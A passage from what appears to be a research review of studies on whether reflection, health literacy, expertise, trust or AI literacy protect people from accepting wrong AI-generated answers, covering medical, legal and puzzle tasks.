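Shaw and Nave could not test cognitive reflection itself in this way, because the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) was the task. Their experiments can't show whether someone who does well on the CRT also resists wrong answers about medicine or law.

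### People who leave decisions to others

People who prefer to let someone else decide may be at risk from wrong AI answers. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency, which psychologists call buckpassing, in *Passing the Buck to AI*. People who score high on it agree with statements such as "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." The study also measured vigilance, the habit of gathering information carefully before deciding, and hypervigilance, a rushed and anxious way of deciding.

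Their 810 volunteers, from 69 countries, judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. For each statement, participants could look at ChatGPT's verdict and then at its explanation. Four of the ten verdicts were wrong, and the instructions warned that the AI might not always be accurate.

People high in buckpassing looked at the verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for people low in it. They were also more likely to report relying on the AI most or all of the time (20% against 12%). Time spent reading an opened explanation averaged 14 seconds. It fell by about 0.4 seconds for each point on the 12-point buckpassing scale and rose by about half a second for each point of vigilance.

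These differences are small. The three decision-making patterns together accounted for 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked at a verdict. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI, the link with buckpassing was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

Mei and colleagues conclude that buckpassers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how often anyone accepted a wrong verdict. Buckpassers judged the statements about as accurately as everyone else. That isn't very reassuring, because a typical buckpasser looked at less than one extra verdict over ten statements, and that verdict was more likely to be right than wrong.

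### Questions that people can't work out

CRT puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, which is rarely true of the questions people ask an assistant. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used questions that most people can't answer by thinking harder. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 online participants got one two-choice question on each subject.

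Participants first answered alone and got 55% right, when guessing would have got about 50%. They would score 55% if they knew about one answer in ten and guessed the rest. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, typically for about seven minutes per question, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on three and wrong on one.

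After the conversations, participants gave the model's answer an average probability of 81%, up from 53%. On average, the odds they gave it rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But they still ended up favouring the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong.

Numeracy correlated with accuracy at 0.25, while scores on the CRT-2, a test of cognitive reflection, had no significant relation to it. Someone who always accepted the model's direct answer would have got 75% right, and participants averaged 71%. Numerate people may therefore have done better partly by accepting more of the right answers, so the correlation doesn't show that they resisted wrong ones.

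Neither numeracy nor the CRT-2 predicted how far people moved towards the AI's answer in the full statistical models, which also accounted for subject and for differences between people and questions. This is the main evidence that these skills don't protect people on hard questions, but it is weak for two reasons.

One limitation is that the statistical models tested whether numerate or reflective people deferred less overall, not whether they deferred less when the AI was wrong and more when it was right. As in Shaw and Nave's second study, these tests could have missed an advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones.

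The study was also small. With 192 participants, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20 and would often miss a smaller one. The headline studies found links between cognitive reflection and acceptance of false claims that were not much stronger than that, and their participants each judged 40 false statements. Here each person saw only one wrong answer, which is a very crude measure of how well someone resists wrong answers.

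### Does reflection help only people who could solve the problem anyway?

The two sets of results would be consistent if reflection protected people only when they could have found the answer unaided. People who stop to check the price of the ball can work out that 10 cents is wrong, but thinking for longer doesn't help them check a Lojban sentence if they don't know the language.

This appealing explanation rests on a poor comparison. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition and fluid intelligence, while Recchia and colleagues measured numeracy and cognitive reflection, and the two studies defined deference differently. It is better to test what the explanation implies.

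People who could find the right answer alone often get it wrong when a chatbot contradicts them. In Shaw and Nave's first study, assuming that people who consulted a wrong chatbot were as able as everyone else, about 46 of every 100 would have been right without it, and about 27 of those 46 ended up wrong. Doctors do better, but in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), those who had been right unaided resisted wrong advice only 65% of the time.

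People resist wrong AI answers no better when a question tests memory than when it tests reasoning. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films that their AI model almost always got wrong, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People answered about 28% of the questions correctly without AI, but only 9% with it.

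When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people $0.10 for each right answer and deducted $0.10 for each wrong one, those with AI answered between 14% and 17% of questions correctly. The payments led them to use more of what they knew, but recovered only part of the accuracy lost with AI. Evidently, users who are able to answer a question can still get it wrong if they accept the assistant's answer without first trying to work it out themselves.

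Contrary to what the explanation implies, people can also resist wrong answers to questions they can't answer themselves. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome the model's wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had simply switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40 others, people who didn't know the law or the language had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or done both.

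Recchia and colleagues don't report whether these 40 conversations came from people with higher CRT-2 scores, though reflective people seem more likely to cross-examine a chatbot. Cross-examination also depends on the chatbot contradicting itself. GPT-3.5 did so readily, but the researchers warn that questioning may not expose a more capable model whose wrong answers are consistent.

Thoughtfulness may even make people worse at judging AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted writing, people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking judged the AI's output less accurately (odds ratio 0.72). In the headline studies, the same trait went with better judgement. Accuracy in the writing task also fell when people "corrected" output that had nothing wrong with it, so open-minded people may have doubted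 the AI too much.

Reflection can help users resist a wrong answer when they have something to check it against, such as their own solution, a memory or another part of the same answer, but it doesn't guarantee that they will check.

### Two invented risk figures

Suppose someone asks an assistant about a drug for preventing strokes. In the drug's trial, 4.0% of untreated patients and 3.8% of treated patients had a stroke. The assistant lacks these figures and makes up a result.

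In one version, the assistant answers that the drug cuts the risk of stroke from 4% to 3%, a reduction of 25%, and so prevents 25 strokes for every 100 people treated. A numerate reader can catch this error without knowing any medicine. Only four of every 100 untreated people would have a stroke, so no drug could prevent 25. By the assistant's own percentages, the drug would prevent one. The assistant applied the 25% to all 100 people instead of to the four strokes.

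In the other version, the assistant answers that the drug cuts the risk from 4% to 3% and so prevents one stroke for every 100 people treated. The arithmetic is correct, but the real drug prevents one stroke for every 500 people treated, so the answer makes it look five times as effective as it is. Readers who haven't seen the trial can't detect this error through numeracy or reflection. A numerate reader may even trust the answer more after checking the arithmetic.

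*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports the distinction. In its experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, as in the first version, or when there were clickable sources, which a reader of the second version needs. A consistent explanation without sources made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

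Looking things up doesn't always work, though. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers read answers from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching them online. Afterward they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The researchers suspect that finding support for any part of an answer raised people's confidence in all of it. A reader who confirms that the stroke drug exists, and that 4% of untreated patients had a stroke, may never check the 3%.

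## Does health literacy protect people from wrong medical answers?

No published experiment appears to have tested people's health literacy (their ability to find, understand, judge and use health information) and then counted how many wrong medical answers they accept from an AI assistant. The closest study found no clear link between health literacy and trust, but its participants rated their own health literacy, and hardly any rated it low. In a large trial, people gained little from chatbots that could have given them the right answer, but that is a different problem from believing a wrong one. Medical knowledge could still protect people where arithmetic doesn't, since a reader who knew how much stroke drugs usually achieve might have doubted the invented 3%.

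### Tested and self-rated health literacy

Researchers measure health literacy either by giving people a task or by asking them how well they cope. One common test is the Newest Vital Sign, which nurses gave to Swedish liver patients in *Predictive factors for limited health literacy among persons with cirrhosis*. Each patient answered six questions about a nutrition label while looking at it. Four or more correct answers counted as normal health literacy, and fewer suggested it was limited. For one question, patients have to work out the calories in the whole container by multiplying the calories per serving by the number of servings. The test overlaps heavily with numeracy tests and requires almost no medical knowledge.

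Self-ratings are quicker to collect. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* used the eHealth Literacy Scale, which asks people to rate their own skill with online health information on eight items and gives a total between 8 and 40. Other surveys use only a few questions, such as "How confident are you filling out medical forms by yourself?" in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026).

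A person can do well on a health literacy test and rate their own literacy low, or the reverse. Someone who misreads labels without noticing has no reason to feel unsure, while a pharmacist who often looks up drug interactions may report being only "somewhat confident". Self-ratings partly measure self-assurance, which could make a person either more willing to challenge an assistant or less likely to check its answers.

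Low health literacy is common, although the usual figures are old. *Evaluation of Generative Language Models in Personalizing Medical Information* repeats the widely cited estimate that only 12% of Americans have proficient health literacy. That matches the US Department of Education's 2003 National Assessment of Adult Literacy, a performance test that put 53% of adults at an intermediate level and 36% in the two lowest groups.

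People from those two groups seem to be scarce in online studies of AI. In *ReLay* (2026), an experiment on AI-written summaries of medical information, all 128 participants correctly answered a numeracy question about risk reduction, so the question couldn't distinguish the more literate from the less literate. The researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been more health-literate than the public.

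### Bad advice about common symptoms

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. The exchanges were about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Ten replies gave accurate advice and five inaccurate. Some sounded confident and others tentative, and about half included a disclaimer. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and the researchers decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician to check.

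Participants trusted the inaccurate advice 2.0 points less than the accurate advice on a seven-point scale. They agreed that the advice was accurate for 75% of the accurate replies and 23% of the inaccurate ones. If agreement counts as acceptance, those rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.43 and a threshold (c) of about 0.04. The puzzle-solvers in Shaw and Nave's first study had a lower d′, 0.62, and were much more willing to accept the chatbot's suggestions.

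The errors in this study were probably easier to spot than most fabrications. One reply told a user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", and only 11% of participants thought this was accurate. Another attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and 36% accepted that. People could reject both replies by following the rule that worrying symptoms deserve a doctor's attention, but that rule wouldn't help them notice an invented drug dose.

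Participants rated their health literacy by answering one question, on a five-point scale, about how confident they were in understanding health information. Trust was 0.11 points lower for each step up the scale, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% CI −0.30 to 0.07, p = 0.23). Age was not significantly related to trust either (−0.06 per step, p = 0.33).

This is weak evidence that health literacy makes no difference. Only six of the 115 participants said they were not confident, so the study could hardly compare people with low and high self-rated health literacy. The interval also includes a sizeable difference, a fall in trust of up to 1.2 points over the four steps from the bottom of the scale to the top.

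The statistical model, like those of Recchia and colleagues, also tested only for a difference in overall trust. Suppose health-literate people trusted the ten accurate replies 0.2 points more than others did and the five inaccurate ones 0.4 points less. They would be better at telling the two apart, but their average trust would be the same as everyone else's.

Even a better analysis of self-rated health literacy could miss a real benefit of tested health literacy. Suppose tested literacy correlates at −0.30 with acceptance of wrong answers and at 0.30 with self-rated literacy. If self-ratings relate to acceptance only through tested literacy, their correlation with acceptance is −0.30 × 0.30, or −0.09. A study would need nearly 1,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

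The chatbot's tone made little difference. On average, participants rated the tentative replies as sounding about as confident as the confident ones (5.0 and 4.9 out of 7). They rated the accurate replies as sounding more confident than the inaccurate ones (5.4 and 4.0), so they may have thought advice sounded confident because they already found it convincing. But the 15 exchanges did not combine accuracy, tone and disclaimers in every way, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the study can't isolate the effect of any one feature.

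Disclaimers had no consistent effect either. The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for those without. The highest figure was for the reply that dismissed heartburn, probably because the advice itself alarmed people. Fuller warnings about health risks may work better, since *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that they reduced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

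### Answers that doctors doubted

People find errors harder to spot when the answers respond to real medical questions. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers classed 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

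They then ran three experiments with about 100 people in each. In the second, participants rated a mixture of AI and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. The ratings other than validity are on a five-point scale:

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
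| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did at least as well as the doctors' answers on every measure, though none of the differences was statistically significant. If we count a rating of "valid" as acceptance, the two AI columns give a d′ of about 0.52 and a c of about −1.39. These participants were much worse at telling good answers from poor ones (d′) than those who judged the advice about common symptoms, and much more inclined to accept both (c).

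One patient, for example, asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Both answers sound reasonable, and a person could get full marks on the nutrition label test without knowing which to believe.

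However, the comparison exaggerates how badly people were fooled. An answer counted as low-accuracy if three of the four physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than clearly wrong. The doctors' replies were also a poor benchmark, since some were hurried and full of typos. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing their source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's, so participants who rated the two about equally had reached a similar judgment.

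Shekar and colleagues compared kinds of answers rather than kinds of people, so their results don't show whether participants with higher health literacy did better. They do show that how hard an error is to spot matters a great deal, so an experiment on health literacy that used only blatant errors, or only obscure ones, could easily produce a misleading result.

### Trusting oneself more than doctors

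Some people rate their understanding of health highly because they distrust doctors. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, measured this outlook, which they call medical scepticism, with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agree with that statement would presumably also say they are confident that they understand health information, however much they know.

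In this preregistered experiment, 1,502 Americans read health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, they rated the human nurse's advice as more credible (3.53) than the AI nurse's (3.13) or ChatGPT's (3.21).

More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but scepticism had no statistically significant correlation with ratings of ChatGPT (−0.04) or the human nurse (−0.08). The finding was exploratory, and the difference between the two AI sources is odd, because if scepticism made people trust AI in general as an alternative to doctors, it should have raised ChatGPT's ratings too. People with more experience of AI tools rated every source as slightly more competent, including the human nurse, so experience didn't specifically increase their trust in AI.

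Landrum and colleagues' experiment measured how credible people found a source. It could not show whether people could detect the source's errors, because the researchers did not vary the accuracy of the advice. They did vary whether the advice matched common expectations. In the chest-pain scenario, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, while the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the unexpected advice about half a point less credible in this scenario, and 0.2 points less credible in a scenario about diet and cholesterol.

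People may not have needed much medical judgement to reject the false reassurance in Denecke and Gabarron's study. Someone who distrusts any reassurance about worrying symptoms will reject it whether it is true or false. The same habit could make people more likely to believe fabricated answers that fit their expectations, such as an invented statistic supporting a doctor's visit.

### Good advice that didn't get through

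People can come to harm with a medical chatbot even without believing false statements. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied what happens when people have to hold the conversation themselves. The 1,298 British participants each received up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who develops a sudden, severe headache. They had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

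Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which usually meant a search engine or a trusted site such as that of Britain's National Health Service. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
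| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies a rate of at most 48%. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

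Much of the loss came from users giving the chatbot incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user supplied more symptoms later. Partly as a result, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% when they had the full scenario.

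Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition, so users left it out in roughly half of the cases where the chatbot had mentioned one. Chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list of relevant conditions. Users named 1.3 conditions on average, and 39% of these were on the list, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

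The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In another case, two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot correctly sent one of them, who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to emergency care. It told the other, who did not mention this, to lie down in a dark room.

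*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed people a finished answer, so they didn't have to describe symptoms. Its 600 German participants read a real patient's case and decided whether it called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again. Accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT (from 54.8% to 54.2%) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada.

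So better descriptions of symptoms may not be enough to make a chatbot useful. But the before-and-after figures don't distinguish people who ignored good advice from people who followed bad advice. ChatGPT's advice may also have been little better than what participants had decided on their own. The result for Ada at least shows that people will change their minds when they see helpful advice.

### Where health literacy might matter

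Only one of these failures, failing to detect an error, is overreliance. A person who leaves out an important symptom is more likely to get a wrong answer. Someone who doesn't act on good advice loses its benefit, but an acceptance rate for wrong answers doesn't measure that loss. One person can experience several of these failures in one conversation. The user with the headache left out its sudden onset, got dangerous advice as a result, and then had to decide whether to believe it.

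Health literacy should help people catch errors that contradict basic health knowledge or the answer's own arithmetic, but it probably does little against an obscure fabrication, such as a made-up dose. It may help more with describing symptoms, because people who don't know that sudden onset matters may not think to mention it. According to the studies reviewed in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, patients also need to know how to word a question and follow it up. The review suggests that people with lower health literacy may struggle to judge whether an answer is accurate or relevant.

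Higher health literacy might sometimes make people easier to persuade. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, information about the benefits of a medical AI device raised the chance of accepting it by 19 percentage points among people with high reading health literacy and by 12 points among people with low reading health literacy. That response seems sensible if the information is true, but if an assistant invents the benefits, the people who understand the explanation best could be the most persuaded by it.

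Bean and colleagues couldn't test these possibilities because they asked about education, fluency in English, internet use, medical expertise and experience with language models, but not about health literacy. Other research on AI and health literacy has mostly examined texts rather than readers. Of the 18 studies in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Health Literacy*, only five involved participants, and the largest of those had 109. One of the others tested whether GPT-4 could make surgical consent forms easier to read. Easier wording may help people understand correct information, but it also makes fabricated information easier to absorb.

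### Newer models and simulated patients

The models in Bean and colleagues' trial date from 2024. Developers have since replaced them with models that have more medical knowledge but still make dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent cases were and made major safety errors, particularly in high-risk situations. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also gave 60 written cases directly to OpenAI's health assistant.

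Neither study involved members of the public, so it is unclear how much ordinary users gain from the newer models. A chatbot that asked better questions could draw out symptoms that people forget to mention. But Bean and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own scores are a poor guide to how well its users will do. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of related medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

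Researchers sometimes use language models to simulate patients instead of studying real users, which is cheaper and can make it easy to vary health literacy. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* used 60 invented personas who differed in traits including health literacy, trust in medicine and anxiety. *Ask or Answer* (2026) used a model to simulate users who differed in health literacy and in how committed they were to false beliefs, because recruiting enough real people for long conversations would have been difficult and expensive.

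Bean and colleagues tested how well a simulated patient can stand in for a real one by repeating their trial with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it to act as someone with no medical knowledge and to use everyday language. It still named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%. Real people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. GPT-4o's results also varied far less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, the simulated patients either all chose the right action or all chose a wrong one.

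The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Across the scenarios, the simulated patients' success in choosing an action was only weakly related to real people's success, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated to real people's. Telling a model to lack medical knowledge evidently didn't make it behave like a person who lacks it, so telling it to have low health literacy may not work either.

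*Ask or Answer* had people check that each simulated user matched its assigned level of health literacy and kept to it throughout the conversation. This check can confirm that the simulated users fit the reviewers' idea of a patient with low health literacy, but it can't establish how often real patients with low health literacy would accept the same wrong advice.

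## Do subject knowledge, trust in AI, AI literacy or age set users apart?

A nutrition-label test doesn't measure the medical knowledge that doctors have, and experienced doctors are harder to mislead with wrong AI advice than beginners. People who trust AI also accept more wrong answers, although it is unclear how far the trust comes first. There is much less evidence on AI literacy and age, and most of it covers how people rate themselves rather than which answers they accept.

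### What experts can compare an answer with

A fuel buyer who handles coal coke every week would notice at once that the invented heating value of 28.0 is too high, but someone who has never bought any couldn't tell, however long they thought about it. In signal detection terms, knowing the subject moves the two bell curves apart because it makes true answers look better and false ones look worse.

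*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows this effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and showed them a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c) in the table are rough estimates that treat every wrong rating after a wrong suggestion as acceptance:

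| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 | −0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 | −0.79 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 | −0.52 |

Some of the wrong ratings were probably the radiologists' own mistakes, so the true sensitivities may be higher. The very experienced readers resisted far more of the wrong suggestions and did just as well with the right ones, so caution alone doesn't explain their better results. When the suggestion was wrong, they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

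Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both the public and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. When a language model explained the AI's verdict in words, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points where it was wrong. When they saw only the verdict and a confidence level, the effects were smaller, with a rise of 8.6 points and a fall of 14.6.

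The explanations therefore made lay people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right. Zewe adds in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that vague or generic explanations convinced them more. Orson Xu suggests in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's own department, Columbia DBMI, that experts check an explanation against what they know, while for a beginner the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

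The same study included 153 primary care doctors, whose accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. Xu and colleagues call them resilient, but they had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could hardly make them do worse. They also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right for about 79% of the photographs, but with its help the doctors' first diagnosis was right for only 33%. The correct disease was among their three permitted guesses about 60% of the time, so many doctors seem to have added the AI's answer to their list without putting it first.

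A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got nothing right when the AI was wrong, and the share of deferential participants was an estimated 7 percentage points higher among students than doctors (95% CI 0.4 to 13). The label is misleading because each person saw only two or three wrong predictions. At an accuracy of 11.5%, about three quarters of the doctors would have counted as deferential even if they had ignored the AI completely. The students also relied more on the AI when it was right, which suggests they had a lower threshold for accepting its answers, not just lower sensitivity.

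Other research also suggests that experts are more cautious. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises studies in which novices tended to follow even poor AI advice, while experts tended to discount even good advice. Experienced radiologists, for example, are more likely to ignore a correct suggestion that contradicts their first diagnosis. Some of this caution may come from overconfidence rather than expertise. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence accepted too little AI advice.

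People who know little about a subject also have the most to gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced doctors but not those of specialists, though the gains shrank markedly when the model's output was biased. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after consulting AI and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students improved most. But both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they apparently couldn't tell good influence from bad.

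### Experts who don't check

Subject knowledge protects people only if they use it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the rest received ones with deliberate errors in three cases.

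The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the loss averaged about 28 points in the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so those who did must have lost more, roughly 40 points. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but the trained doctors were clearly still vulnerable.

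Lawyers who file invented citations fail in a different way. No lawyer remembers every decided case, so a fabricated citation can look as genuine as a real one, even to a specialist. Lawyers do know how to look the case up and read it, which should make their sensitivity close to perfect, but until they check, it may be little better than a lay person's.

Many of them evidently skip that step. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. It contained 1,455 cases in May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, a separate British list by the barrister Lee (2026), includes both suspected and confirmed cases.

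In August 2026 a Florida appeals court found at least 46 fabrications in one attorney's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Checking can also fail because several lawyers share the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers at fault for a Delaware brief with AI-invented authorities. One of them had received the brief at the last minute.

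Even a warning doesn't always lead to a proper check. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyers who filed it admitted revising it with an AI tool without verifying the citations. Their corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

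These court cases show that professional knowledge and even the threat of a fine don't always prevent overreliance. But they can't establish that lawyers are more vulnerable than other people, because Charlotin's database covers any party who relied on invented material, including people without a lawyer. Courts never see the fabrications that lawyers catch before filing, so we also can't calculate from these cases how often lawyers accept fabricated answers.

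### Trust is an attitude, acceptance is an act

People who trust AI may not always accept its answers, and people who distrust it may still use them. For example, a patient who trusts ChatGPT may reject its advice about a drug because a pharmacist disagreed, while a student who distrusts it may paste one of its references into an essay due in ten minutes. Surveys that ask people to rate their trust therefore don't measure acceptance. Measuring that requires giving people answers and seeing which ones they adopt.

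The two are clearly related, since trust made the largest difference of the three traits in Shaw and Nave's experiments. But most research on who trusts AI has no measure of acceptance. An example is a survey of 115 Edinburgh students by Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5:

| Comparison | Average trust | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
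|---|---|---|
| Used ChatGPT more than once a week / less often | 3.43 / 2.85 | 0.58 (0.22 to 0.94) |
| Said they understood language models / did not or were unsure | 3.06 / 3.35 | −0.29 (−0.62 to 0.04) |
| Studied computer science / another subject | 3.29 / 3.11 | 0.18 (−0.18 to 0.54) |

The intervals are rough calculations from the published averages and spreads. Frequent users clearly reported more trust. The lower trust among students who said they understood language models is much less certain. Bouyzourn and Birch found this difference just significant in their own test (p = 0.049), but they made several such comparisons, so one borderline result could easily be chance. Computer science students, who presumably knew more about the technology, trusted ChatGPT no less than others did.

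A sample of 115 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.26, so it can reveal fairly large differences but will miss many smaller ones. Two thirds of these students studied computer science, and all were between 18 and 35, so the results may not apply to the general public. A single survey also can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people trust it or whether people who trust it use it more.

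The students trusted ChatGPT's citations less than most of its other work. But those who thought it was good at referencing tended to trust it most overall, and this belief was the strongest correlate of trust in the survey. Such students might well make the lawyers' mistake, but the survey did not test whether they checked references.

Trust also changes when people notice errors. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of users reported a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations, 20% a minor loss and 49% no change. Some lost trust during the survey itself, after seeing an example of a hallucination. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 of them. Interviewees became more cautious after noticing inaccuracies, but their trust grew when they saw advantages in using ChatGPT.

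Users may therefore trust AI highly partly because they don't notice its errors, as may have happened in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Researchers could test this by measuring trust before the task and following the same people over time.

### Knowing about AI and claiming to know

AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. Researchers either test it or ask people to rate their own, and the results are almost unrelated. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which German-speaking adults did both and found a correlation of 0.055 (interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three came from one research programme and used related self-rating questionnaires, so the correlation may be higher elsewhere. In one of them, however, scores on the AI knowledge test correlated at 0.58 with another knowledge test and at only 0.04 with self-ratings.

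Findings about people who say they understand AI may therefore have almost no bearing on people who actually do, which is another reason for caution about the Edinburgh result. Klein-Avraham and colleagues provide better evidence from a test of 800 Israeli adults. Verí reports that those who knew more about AI's role in society, and about how to judge the knowledge it produces, trusted generative AI less. Another test of AI knowledge, developed with 355 students, was a better predictor of performance on AI-assisted tasks than self-rated skill. Neither finding shows how often people accept wrong answers, but both suggest that tested literacy is a more promising measure than self-rated literacy.

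In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students used a language model for a science task. Their ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of the model nor how well they did.

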